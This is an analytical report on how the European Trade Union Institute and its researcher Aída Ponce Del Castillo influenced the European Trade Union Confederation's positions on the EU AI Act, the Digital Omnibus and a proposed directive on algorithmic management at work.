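# How the European Trade Union Institute has influenced trade union positions on AI regulation in Europe

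## The institute, the confederation and the ways research reaches a union position

The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) is the research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body that represents national and sectoral unions at EU level. Both are based in Brussels. ETUI's researchers study wages, collective bargaining, health and safety at work and, in recent years, how artificial intelligence (AI) in the workplace should be regulated. Over the same years, the ETUC took positions on the EU's AI Act and called for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work, meaning software that processes data to monitor, assess or decide, whether or not it uses AI. The European Parliament then took up algorithmic management, the use of such systems to do or support a manager's tasks, such as hiring, scheduling, monitoring, rating and dismissal. The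 institute's publications and the unions' demands are often similar. It is harder to establish how much of this similarity is due to the institute, and the answer depends partly on how the two organisations work.

The ETUC was founded in 1973. LobbyFacts' *European Trade Union Confederation* (2025), a copy of the confederation's entry in the EU register of lobbyists, lists 93 national confederations in 41 countries and ten European federations, each of which groups the unions of one or more sectors. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, puts the total membership at 45 million and notes that the EU recognises the ETUC as the only representative cross-sectoral union organisation at European level. Because of this recognition, the European Commission must consult the ETUC, but not ETUI, as one of the social partners (the representatives of employers and workers)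 before it proposes social legislation.

The confederation's policy staff is small. In January 2025 the ETUC declared 23 people who spent part of their time on lobbying, equal to 7.2 full-time posts. They covered subjects ranging from migration and public services to technical standards and digitalisation. A staff of that size can hardly do original research on all of them, so the ETUC probably relies on its institute for a subject as technical as AI.

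### How the ETUC adopts a position

An ETUC resolution is a policy text that the Executive Committee adopts as the confederation's official position. Under the ETUC constitution (2023), a Congress meets every four years and sets the general strategy. Between congresses, the Executive Committee meets at least four times a year and decides what position to take towards the EU institutions and the employers' organisations. Its members come from the affiliates, roughly in proportion to size. A national confederation with up to a million members has one seat, while one with more than seven million has five. The sectoral federations have between one and three seats each, and the women's and youth committees also have a few.

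The Secretariat, which consists of the General Secretary and the other elected officers, drafts the documents for every statutory meeting and can convene working groups. Standing committees, open to all affiliates, prepare the Executive Committee's work. The Steering Committee, which the Executive Committee chooses from its own members, then sets the agenda and makes recommendations. ETUC's *Minutes of the Steering Committee meeting of 06 December 2023* (2024) record one such recommendation, on a budget rather than a policy text. The Steering Committee endorsed the 2024 budget and recommended that the Executive Committee approve it.

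The Executive Committee must seek the widest possible agreement. If it votes, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes of the members present or represented, and the meeting is valid only if two thirds of the full members are present or represented. A proposal that wins at least half the votes but less than two thirds goes back to the Secretariat to be reconsidered. In urgent cases, the committee can decide in writing, and the Steering Committee can decide on urgent action within policies already agreed. Not every public ETUC demand has therefore gone through its own resolution.

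The confederation's constitution refers to ETUI only indirectly, in Article 22, which provides that institutes set up by the confederation shall assist the Secretariat in its work. The institute has no seat on the Executive Committee and no vote. Its research can enter a text when the Secretariat drafts it, but the text then needs the support of affiliates that have their own priorities and, in some cases, their own research institutes. An ETUI proposal that appears in an adopted resolution has therefore passed a demanding procedure. But the two-thirds rule also favours demands that most affiliates already held before any researcher wrote them down, so the proposal's adoption may not reflect ETUI's influence.

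### How independent the institute is

ETUC's page *Organisation and people* describes ETUI as the confederation's "independent research and training centre". On Think Tanks' directory entry *European Trade Union Institute* dates the institute to 1978 and describes its work as "intellectually independent research on topics of strategic importance for trade unions". The Polish union Solidarność goes further in *What is the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI)?*, which places the institute's expertise "in the service of workers' interests". ETUI's supporters claim that its researchers reach their own conclusions, but they do not claim that the institute stands apart from the unions' cause.

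Eurofound reports that the ETUC set up ETUI but that the institute's own administrative bodies run it. The separation between their leaderships can still be slight. On Think Tanks lists Philippe Pochet as head of ETUI in 2023, Isabelle Schömann in 2024 and Andrew Watt in 2025. Schömann was a serving ETUC officer in 2024, having been elected deputy general secretary at its Berlin congress in May 2023, according to Social Europe's author profile, *Isabelle Schömann*. If the directory is right, one of the ETUC's leaders ran its independent institute for part of 2024. Watt took over in October 2024, according to the European Commission's biography, *Andrew Watt*. He came from the Macroeconomic Policy Institute of the Hans-Böckler Foundation, the German unions' own research foundation.

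*Isabelle Schoemann*, a biography from EFRAG, the European body that advises on company reporting standards, shows that Schömann was a senior researcher at ETUI from 2005 to 2016. She then advised the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, and in 2019 became the ETUC officer in charge of digitalisation, among other subjects. A former ETUI researcher therefore led the confederation's digital policy when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Someone with that background knows whom to consult at the institute, and informal conversations would not appear in citations. Her career does not prove ETUI's influence, however, because she had left the institute three years before she took the post and had her own expertise in labour law.

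The European Union co-funds the institute, according to a notice on an ETUI training website, and Eurofound also mentions EU support. Neither source gives the amount or the unions' contribution, so it is unclear how far the institute depends on EU money. The ETUC also receives EU funds, which it says support social dialogue meetings and training, among other things, while its affiliates' fees pay for staff and activities. Its register entry shows a grant of €486,863 for its work on technical standards in 2023 and one of €697,731 for 2025. These are grants to the ETUC, not to ETUI. EU funding gives the institute a source of income other than the unions, which may weaken their control over it. It has not led ETUI to endorse EU policy, as the institute's recent writing on the Commission's digital plans shows.

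According to the same notice, the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the EU or ETUI. ETUI's briefs carry a similar disclaimer. A brief is therefore not already an ETUC position, so an account of ETUI's influence has to explain any agreement between the two. The disclaimer is a weaker guarantee of independence. It separates ETUI from its authors' opinions, but it cannot show that they would be as free to publish a conclusion that hurt the unions' case as one that helped it.

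The claim that ETUI is independent therefore holds only in a limited sense. ETUI has its own governing bodies, and its authors publish their own conclusions under their names. But it is not neutral between employers and workers, and outside bodies do not treat it as neutral. Eurofound's *Management Board* listing, for example, places an ETUI staff member, Aline Hoffmann, in the unions' group with an ETUC officer. The institute's purpose is partisan, but its legal and empirical arguments may still be sound, and readers have to judge each one separately.

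### Ponce Del Castillo and her colleagues

Most of ETUI's work on AI regulation comes from one person, Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher in the institute's Foresight Unit. She has a doctorate in law and a master's degree in bioethics, and has also worked on other emerging technologies, particularly nanotechnology. She once headed ETUI's health and safety unit, according to CPDP's *Aida Ponce Del Castillo*, a speaker biography from an annual data protection conference. She also coordinated the workers' group on the committee that advises the Commission on safety and health at work (European Science-Media Hub, *Aida Ponce del Castillo*). Lawmakers in workplace health and safety are used to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. Her writing on AI, including an early brief from 2020 on why workers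 need regulation, draws on this principle.

Her output ranges from legal commentary to open advocacy. In November 2025 the ETUI (2025) announced a technical brief in which she analysed a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the General Data Protection Regulation and what it means for algorithmic management. In the online magazine Social Europe she has attacked the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU rules on data and AI, as "a deregulatory intervention that weakens workers' data rights" (Social Europe, *Aida Ponce Del Castillo*). It is not improper for a researcher to take sides in public, but it means that her work gives the unions argument as well as evidence.

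Other ETUI researchers supply more of the empirical material. Agnieszka Piasna and Wouter Zwysen wrote a working paper on digital labour platforms and migrant workers, which European Sources Online's *European Trade Union Institute (ETUI)* dates to 2024. Platforms are where software most visibly assigns tasks and rates workers, so research on who works there is relevant to algorithmic management even when it does not address AI law. The institute's health and safety specialists have also moved towards the topic, and AI was the theme of their 2025 annual conference.

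### Standing outside the unions

Ponce Del Castillo's clearest outside roles are at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. OECD's *Aida Ponce* lists her in its working group on AI governance and in an expert group on AI risk and accountability. OECD's *Aida Ponce Del Castillo* adds an expert group on AI policies and a working party on bio-, nano- and converging technologies. In Belgium, she has sat on a committee for the national AI development plan. These positions give her access to discussions where officials compare drafts and definitions. The OECD lists her under "Trade unions", so she takes part at least partly as a representative of one interest among several, not as a neutral expert.

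The evidence suggests that the confederation, rather than the institute, represents unions at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that negotiated an international convention on AI. The Council recognises the ETUC as a representative union organisation, and the OECD's biographies of Ponce Del Castillo mention no role for her at the Council. Invitations for her to speak are easier to find, though organisers invite speakers for many reasons, including balance on a panel. Informa Connect's *Aida Ponce Del Castillo* lists her as a speaker at a forum on AI regulation in Brussels in September 2025, in a session on regulated industries and high-risk systems.

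A citation proves that someone knew a text and found it useful, perhaps only as an example of what unions think. A body followed ETUI only if the institute's work led it to take a position it would not otherwise have taken, or to take it sooner or in a different form. Seats and invitations cannot establish that. Unions' use of the institute's work cannot establish it either, since training and informing them is part of the institute's job. The confederation itself held the meeting most directly relevant to legislation in the ETUC's register entry. On 22 January 2025 it met a head of unit in the Commission's employment department to discuss a possible initiative on algorithmic management. ETUI research may have informed the ETUC's contribution to that meeting, but the entry gives only the subject.

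### The law at issue

The AI Act is an EU regulation of 2024, so it applies directly in every member state. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses outright, including systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. This category covers many uses in employment, including software that filters job applications, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitors and evaluates performance. Most duties fall on the company that develops the system. Employers who use it have fewer, but they must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. Software that only carries out rules written by people can fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even when it sets workers' shifts.

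A directive, by contrast, binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to reach it, so each must write the directive's goals or minimum standards into national law by a deadline. Much of EU labour law takes this form because national systems of collective bargaining and worker representation vary so widely. The nearest example, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, restricts automated monitoring and decision-making and requires human oversight of them. It covers only work organised through digital labour platforms, so it does not protect a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

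Much of what an EU law can contain depends on which article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU it is based on. Article 114, the main basis of the AI Act, allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. Its second paragraph excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons". Article 153 is the basis for laws on working conditions, health and safety, and informing and consulting workers. Directives under it set minimum standards, and member states remain free to protect workers better. Article 153 does not cover pay or the right to strike, and on some subjects, such as protection against dismissal, governments must agree unanimously. The choice of article matters to unions because laws under Article 153 are designed around workers rather than around a product and its market.

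### Telling influence from resemblance

Five kinds of evidence can help separate ETUI's influence from mere agreement on the AI Act, the proposed directive and the Parliament's initiative. Explicit citation is the simplest. If an ETUC resolution names an ETUI brief, its drafters had read the brief, although they may have added the reference to support a demand they had already settled on. A missing citation proves little, because the two staffs can work closely together.

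Shared wording can be stronger evidence of influence if it is unusual. Many organisations in Brussels ask for transparency and human oversight, so a resolution that does the same could have drawn on almost any of them. A distinctive definition or an odd combination of demands is much less likely to appear twice by chance. The order of publication then suggests which organisation influenced the other, although a researcher may circulate a draft months before it is published, or may write a brief because the confederation asked for one. If the confederation asked for the brief, the demand would have come from the ETUC and the argument for it from ETUI.

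Even if the wording matches and the dates fit, a position may have come from affiliates, the sectoral federations, academics, data protection authorities or earlier EU laws. The last check is whether organisations without ties to the ETUI reached the same view. If they did, the unions would probably have reached it without the institute, whose influence would then be limited to the timing, detail or confidence of their position. Regulators and unions outside Europe are better comparisons than national unions within it, because the larger national unions sit on the ETUC's Executive Committee and read the same papers. All five checks apply to both the confederation and legislators, but influence on legislators is harder to trace because they hear from many more people, and an idea that reached them through the ETUC may no longer be identifiable as the ETUI's.

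## The ETUC's positions on the AI Act, 2020 to 2026

The AI Act grew out of a White Paper that the European Commission published in February 2020. The ETUI published a brief on AI regulation the same month, and the ETUC's Executive Committee adopted a resolution on 2 July. Because the brief and the resolution are close in date and subject, the institute's influence should be easier to detect here than in later years, when the ETUC could draw on its own earlier positions.

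### Why ETUI wanted law

Ponce Del Castillo (2020) argued in *Labour in the age of AI* that the EU should govern AI through binding law, with specific protection for workers, who are subordinate to their employers. Much of the brief explains why softer methods would fail. Organisations had by then issued about 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which she found inconsistent and too general for workers' everyday problems. Codes of conduct had no sanctions and little independent monitoring. She gave the example of the Commission's 2008 voluntary code for nanotechnology research, which had no performance standards or evaluation scheme, so nobody could establish whether it had worked.

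She was less hostile to technical standards, the detailed specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on. She thought they could deal with the technical side of AI but not with human behaviour. Helping to draft them requires expertise, money and knowledge of the institutions, and the few people who do so work outside the democratic legislative process. She also doubted that anyone could certify ethics the way they certify a product.

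Ponce Del Castillo mainly proposed updating existing laws instead. The General Product Safety Directive, for example, required producers to assess a product's safety when they put it on the market, but a product that uses machine learning can change afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a single article on employment, Article 88, which lets member states adopt more specific rules. She wanted the EU to revise it, or the European Data Protection Board to widen its scope through guidelines.

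She wanted the precautionary principle to guide these updates. She took it from Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and contrasted it with the "innovation principle", which industry lobbyists devised in 2013 and which appears in no EU treaty. She argued that precaution steers innovation towards safe products and decisions that someone can explain and answer for, rather than stopping it. The legal basis is weaker than she suggests, because Article 191 concerns environmental policy and the definition she quotes covers hazards to the environment and human health. That definition may include software that speeds up work until people fall ill, but it is a poor fit for software that unfairly rejects a job applicant. Her proposal extends the principle beyond such hazards, and the brief offers little argument for doing so.

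### The brief and the resolution compared

Ponce Del Castillo set out seven dimensions that future regulation should address. The ETUC's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020) touches on all seven, though it does not present them as a list and often makes stronger demands.

| Subject | Ponce Del Castillo, February 2020 | ETUC, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Broader Article 88; unions advise data protection authorities | Use of Article 88; unions inform data protection authorities; consent valid in principle only with a collective agreement |
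| Surveillance | Employers justify monitoring case by case; right to disconnect | Ban on intrusive technologies, with rare exceptions |
| Purpose of algorithms | Disclosure of purpose and social effects, since code alone explains little | Audits in relation to purpose; access to source code before use |
| Right to explanation | Practical mechanisms that build on the GDPR | Explainable decisions; independent audits of those that affect workers |
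| Safety with machines | Rules for robots and cyber risks; feedback from workers | Risk assessment, including psychosocial risks, with unions involved |
| Workers' autonomy | Workers make the final decision | Humans remain in control, both workers and managers |
| AI literacy | Critical understanding of AI's role and effect on one's work | The same, with support from the Commission |

The closest match in wording is on the precautionary principle. Ponce Del Castillo wrote that it "can sustain such development, give direction to innovation". In the resolution, it "can sustain technological developments and give direction to innovation". Both texts also criticise the innovation principle for lacking legal standing and refer to Article 191. Two organisations are unlikely to have arrived at this phrase and this contrast independently, even though many might call for precaution.

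The two texts also have smaller similarities on data protection. Ponce Del Castillo proposed that unions advise the national authorities about "the specific situations of workers", and the ETUC wanted unions to give the same authorities information about "specific situations of workers". Both texts refer to how workers' data is "used, stored or shared", though she was concerned with data that leaves the employment relationship and the ETUC with data inside it. Both also define AI literacy as a critical understanding of what AI does to workers' jobs, which is more than the skill of operating it.

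None of the resolution's 27 footnotes cites ETUI. Most cite EU and Council of Europe documents. One cites an article in The Verge about Amazon's automatic dismissal of warehouse workers, which Ponce Del Castillo also cites, but the story was prominent and both could have found it independently. Still, the resolution's wording makes it very unlikely that the institute played no part, and suggests that the drafters had the brief in front of them or worked with its author.

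Ideas also moved from the confederation to the institute. Ponce Del Castillo cites ETUC texts of 2016 and 2020 as evidence that unions had already demanded a say in how employers introduce AI. The 2020 text, *AI – Humans must be in command*, appeared shortly before the White Paper. In it the ETUC wanted workers to become "AI literate", supported a right to explanation and invoked the "Treaty based precautionary principle". The ETUC held these positions before the 2020 brief came out, but they may still have originated with Ponce Del Castillo, because she supports her own passages on precaution and AI literacy with ETUI briefs that she wrote in 2017 and 2018. The 2020 brief most probably supplied wording and legal argument for demands that the ETUC had already made in outline.

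### What the ETUC added

The ETUC wanted employers to bear the burden of proof in disputes over harm from AI, because workers have little access to information about the systems. It had already called for reversing the burden in its statement before the White Paper, so the idea did not come from ETUI. In the brief, Ponce Del Castillo notes how hard it is to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but she does not propose shifting the burden.

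The confederation asked for a surveillance ban covering facial recognition, chip implants and analytics that predict workers' behaviour. It would allow biometric systems only in exceptional cases defined by law or collective agreement. Ponce Del Castillo, who relied on two European Court of Human Rights judgments against employers, wanted each practice to be clearly justified and discussed. Her approach would allow more of the monitoring that workers accept, for instance to prevent accidents, but the outcome would depend more on the balance of power in each workplace.

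The demand for high-risk status came from the Commission's own White Paper, which proposed always treating AI as high-risk when it is used in recruitment or in situations that affect workers' rights. The ETUC welcomed this and asked the Commission to extend it to all employed people and to their working conditions and career prospects. Ponce Del Castillo had been wary of separating high-risk AI from other AI, because how risky an application seems can depend on who benefits from it.

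The two texts also differ on the form regulation should take. The ETUC called on the Commission "to enact new EU law" and wanted a European framework for AI, while Ponce Del Castillo mainly wanted to close gaps in existing legislation. They differ in emphasis, because the ETUC also asked the EU to adapt current rules and she saw a need for some new provisions on workers' data. But the confederation did not simply adopt her programme, since it wanted the Commission's ethics guidelines inside the binding framework, whereas she urged lawmakers to avoid such guidelines.

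### The response to the Commission's proposal

The Commission presented its draft regulation on 21 April 2021. In its assessment, *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the ETUC complained that the draft failed to address the workplace. The draft covered recruitment, task allocation and the evaluation of workers, but the ETUC wanted high-risk status for any AI system used at work. It argued that seemingly harmless applications can damage privacy or health when an employer combines them.

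The ETUC also objected to how the rules would operate. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements, before they go on the market. The ETUC wanted an authorised third party, not the developer, to assess employment systems. It wanted workplace AI kept out of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. It also asked for a union role in governing the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board, because it feared that occasional consultation alongside "a plethora of other organisations" would erode workers' existing rights to information and consultation.

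Isabelle Schömann, the former ETUI researcher who by then led the confederation's digital policy, sent nearly the same text to members of the European Parliament on 7 June. This letter, ETUC's *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021), ended with six demands:

- democratic governance and clear rules that protect workers;
- high-risk status for AI that affects workers' rights and working conditions;
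- human control over AI, with unions involved in its development and use;
- stronger application of the GDPR at work;
- a central role for social dialogue, collective bargaining and consultation;
- application of the precautionary principle.

Schömann dated the demands to the previous October, but their wording closely follows the resolution of July 2020. The letter still shares with the brief an emphasis on precaution and AI literacy, which the ETUC now wanted among employers' obligations. Its points on third-party assessment, sandboxes and the Board do not come from the brief, because they responded to a proposal that did not exist when Ponce Del Castillo wrote the brief. In the same year, ETUI proposed a separate directive on AI at work, and in 2022 the ETUC adopted a resolution calling for one.

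### What the Act granted and refused

The final Act gave unions one important guarantee. Article 2(11), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better where employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. In 2020 the ETUC had asked for a framework that respected national labour market models and collective bargaining. The clause is valuable because a law based on Article 114 might otherwise have prevented governments from going further, but workers benefit from it only if a legislature or a union secures stronger protections.

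The Act's bans are narrower than the one the ETUC wanted. Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work, and Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric systems that sort individuals to deduce, among other things, trade union membership. Employers may still use software that predicts performance, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

Those rules cover most of the employment uses that had worried the ETUC, including task allocation, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) notes. But Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, refused to classify every workplace system as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a developer can even conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, if the developer documents this assessment and the system does not profile people.

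The ETUC had wanted mandatory compliance to include the rights to information, consultation and participation. It obtained only the right to information, through Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform workers. Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance, so most private employers do not have to carry one out. The Act came closer to Ponce Del Castillo's right to explanation. According to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can obtain explanations of individual decisions based on systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment.

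AI literacy entered the Act as Article 4, which required providers (the developers) and deployers (the organisations that use AI) to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act's definition includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harm, which brings it fairly close to ETUI's. But the duty covers only people who operate or use AI for the organisation. A warehouse worker whose pace is monitored by an algorithm does neither, so the employer may not have to train that worker under Article 4, even though this is the person who most needs AI literacy in ETUI's sense.

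The ETUC won almost none of its procedural demands. Developers of employment systems assess their own compliance, and the Act does not exclude workplace AI from sandboxes. The Board consists of member state representatives, while outside interests have a separate advisory forum, much like the arrangement the ETUC had rejected. The Act also leaves the burden of proof to other laws and does not make precaution a general rule.

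None of the gains by itself shows that legislators followed the unions, let alone ETUI. The high-risk category for employment was already in the White Paper. Article 2(11) fits the ETUC's demands well, but unions have long defended national labour law and collective agreements, so the ETUC could have made those demands without an ETUI brief.

Ponce Del Castillo has called the Act deregulatory. There is a case for this, since the Act gives developers a uniform way to sell AI across the EU, largely based on their own assessments, and workers have no say in whether a system passes. But the Act also creates new duties and bans, and Article 2(11) lets governments demand more. For employment, the Act is better described as incomplete than as deregulatory. The ETUC has in practice taken this milder view, defending the Act's protections when the Commission later proposed to change them.

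### Standards

The requirements for high-risk systems are general, and much of what they mean in practice depends on technical standards. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The committees that write these standards therefore have considerable power over matters such as human oversight.

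The ETUC shared Ponce Del Castillo's doubts. In 2020 it accepted private norms only as a complement to binding law, and in 2021 it wrote of an "important democratic deficit" in most standards organisations. It still took part in standards work. By July 2020 it had set up a trade union task force to follow the AI focus group of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, and it later received EU grants for its work on standards. In 2021 it asked for standards made in Europe because adopting international ones might neglect European values.

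Joining the standards process is a reasonable response to the problem Ponce Del Castillo described. If standards will determine how the law works, unions lose more by staying away than by taking part in a process they distrust. But their presence does not remove the imbalance in money and expertise, and it may make the standards look more representative than they are.

Work on the standards has also been slow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. By then the delay had given the EU a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

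### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The ETUC called it "the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history" in *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley*. Parliament nevertheless approved the part on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments took effect at the end of July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

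For most workers, the most important change is the postponement of the rules for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Articles 26(7) and 27, so the Act does not yet require employers to tell workers about such systems. Even after the rules take effect, developers may keep supplying a model that was already on the market without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. Monitoring software that companies sell today could therefore remain outside the rules for years.

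The EU also weakened Article 4. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators cited the burden on companies, especially small ones. In *AI at work* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA had asked the EU to delete the article and revise the duty to inform workers. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the ETUC and industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, denounced the change. Article 4 is the provision of the Act whose vocabulary most resembles ETUI's, although the original duty was already hard to enforce because it required only a company's best efforts.

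The amendments moved the rules on sandboxes further from what the ETUC had asked for in 2021. They allow a new sandbox at EU level and extend testing in real conditions, outside sandboxes, to AI in regulated products. They left Articles 2(11) and 5(1)(f) unchanged.

The ETUC objected most sharply to the change for machinery. The EU removed AI in machines from the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The ETUC argued that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, in a statement reposted by the Estonian confederation EAKL as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). Two ETUC officers, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, returned to the subject after the amendments took effect, according to EUROGIP's *The European Trade Union Confederation's position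 on the adoption of the Omnibus* (2026). The comparable rules for AI in other regulated products also start in August 2028, so the change need not leave a gap if the Commission delivers on time. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the ETUC explained its concern that the protections would remain unsettled until then.

In 2020 Ponce Del Castillo had herself recommended updating machinery law to deal with AI, but she wanted to add protection where none existed. The EU has now moved requirements out of a law that already contained them. The dispute shows why the confederation preferred a general AI law, since rules spread across sectors are harder for unions to follow and defend.

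Other parts of the Omnibus package concern the GDPR, whose protections for workers both ETUI and the ETUC had wanted to strengthen. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that the proposals would give employers more room to refuse workers' requests for their data, including requests that unions support. When Parliament adopted its position on the AI amendments, industriAll Europe concluded that the vote had strengthened the case for dedicated legislation on AI at work.

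## The call for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work

In June 2021, two months after the Commission published its draft AI Act, Ponce Del Castillo (2021), in *The AI Regulation*, called for an "ad hoc directive on AI in employment". She argued that the Commission had ignored what is specific to AI at work and that, because it focused on high-risk applications, most other uses would face no evaluation and were "de facto authorised". She added that developers would check the high-risk systems themselves. Holtgrewe, Junte and colleagues (2024), in *Developments in Algorithmic Management from an IR-perspective*, a study co-funded by the Commission, quote her complaint that developers need not remove a risk and are "simply expected to notice it, monitor it" and inform others about it.

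The unions were still trying to improve the AI Act. The ETUC letter of 7 June 2021 asked members of the European Parliament (MEPs) for changes to the draft and did not mention a directive. That same month, UNI Europa, the federation of service workers' unions, asked for high-risk status for all workplace AI and for independent public assessment in its *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021). It also wanted the EU to revise existing labour law, but did not propose a new law for algorithms. In November, the German confederation DGB discussed the legal problem in more detail in *The German Trade Union Confederation's Position on the EU Commission's draft* (2021), but still asked only for a clause in the AI Act that would let national laws and collective agreements set more specific rules for employment.

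At a webinar hosted by the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak on 9 July 2021, Ponce Del Castillo explained what a directive should contain. According to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*, she wanted it to hold employers accountable for the AI they use, require algorithms that workers can understand and establish a right to contest automated decisions. She also wanted it to include worker representatives, as well as managers, among the humans in command, and to ban systems that profile workers by their biology, emotions or behaviour. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of labour law at Oxford, also spoke and was likewise disappointed with the AI Act.

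She was more cautious in *Artificial intelligence*, an early 2022 article in Social Europe that identified seven gaps in the AI Act and the GDPR. Legislators could amend the draft Act, though she doubted this would be enough because its scope would have to change substantially, or the EU could adopt workplace rules to complement the GDPR and the directive on platform work that the Commission had proposed in December 2021. She did not formally choose between the two and ended by asking for a different AI Act. Unions had good reason to keep both options open. The Act was already under negotiation, whereas a directive needed a new proposal from the Commission, and pressing too hard for one might have given legislators an excuse to leave workers out of the Act.

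On 6 December 2022, the ETUC's Executive Committee adopted a resolution calling for a directive on algorithmic systems at work (ETUC, 2022). The ETUC still demanded changes to the AI Act, but before negotiations had ended it had already concluded that the Act would not protect workers effectively.

### Why the ETUC wanted Article 153

Because Article 114 excludes employees' rights and interests, the ETUC reasoned that the AI Act could not give workers and their representatives the rights they need. The Commission's draft required developers to give information only to "users", meaning employers in the workplace.

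By itself, this would have left a gap for other laws to fill. The ETUC wrote that it would have had no objection in principle to a simple product safety law about placing AI on the market. But the draft also regulated the use of AI. Its first recital, part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose, referred to preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless the regulation expressly allowed it. A national law that limits monitoring software for health reasons, or requires a works council's consent to its use, might then have violated EU law. The ETUC therefore feared that the Act would fail to protect workers and also weaken the national laws that do. In Social Europe's *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights*, labour lawyers similarly warned that the regulation could become a ceiling for labour protection instead of a floor.

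A directive based on Article 153 would avoid both problems, since it could give employees rights directly and leave stronger national rules in place. The ETUC also wanted a clause to stop governments from using the directive to justify lowering existing protection. The ETUC called the proposed law a *lex specialis*, a specific law that takes precedence over a general one.

The fear about national laws is much less justified than it was in 2022, because Article 2(11) of the final Act expressly lets member states protect workers better. The ETUC also somewhat overstated what Article 114 rules out, since legislators included a duty to inform workers in the Act, which is based mainly on that article. But this duty does not include consultation or cover software outside the Act's definition of AI. These omissions are now the stronger argument for a directive.

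The ETUC did not discuss the limits of Article 153. The article requires governments to agree unanimously on rules about co-determination, which is the right of workers' representatives to approve or block a decision. Some of the ETUC's demands come close to that. The article is also a doubtful basis for the data protection rules the ETUC wanted. The Platform Work Directive relies on both Article 153 and Article 16, which covers personal data, and the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) refers to both articles.

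### What the directive would require

The ETUC wanted the directive to cover algorithmic systems "with and without AI" if they process workers' personal data or affect workers in their employment or training. Before introducing such a system, an employer would have to assess its effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality, with the full involvement of workers' representatives, and repeat the assessment regularly. The representatives would learn which data the system uses, who can see it, how jobs will change and whether new physical or psychological risks may arise. They could appoint outside experts at the employer's expense.

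The rules on monitoring would be stricter. Employers could not use algorithmic monitoring unless they proved a justified interest and reached an agreement with a union or workers' representatives. An individual worker's consent would not be enough, because few people can freely refuse their employer. The requirement for a collective agreement resembles German law, which gives works councils a say over technical monitoring. UNI Europa had wanted to protect that law from the AI Act.

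The ETUC wanted to make some practices illegal even with an agreement. Employers would not be allowed to collect data on workers' emotional and psychological state, private conversations or time outside work, or to use applications that predict, for example, whether someone will join a union. A human would have to make every decision that affects the employment relationship, using criteria agreed with the union. The directive would protect managers who depart from the software's advice, and employers would have to counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation.

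Suppose a warehouse operator wants software that times every item a worker picks, compares each worker's speed with a target, warns the slowest and recommends dismissal after three warnings. If managers wrote the rules and the software only applies them, the AI Act may not cover it. If the software learns the target from past data, it is probably high-risk under the Act. The developer then assesses its own product. From December 2027, the employer must inform the workers, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

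Under the ETUC's directive, both versions would face the same rules. The employer would first have to examine with workers' representatives whether the pace could cause injuries or stress and whether the target disadvantages older or pregnant workers. The representatives could have a statistician check the figures. The two sides would then have to agree on monitoring. They might allow the employer to use the data to plan stock movements but not to rank individuals. If the agreement permitted warnings, a manager would have to decide on each one, and could ignore the software when a blocked aisle had slowed the worker down. The worker could challenge the manager's decision.

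The directive would not cap the pace of work. In 2021, UNI Europa asked for unions to negotiate the ratio of output to hours worked, with Amazon's warehouses as one example, but the ETUC's resolution contains no such demand. A bonus tied to picking speed would be even harder to regulate, since Article 153 does not cover pay.

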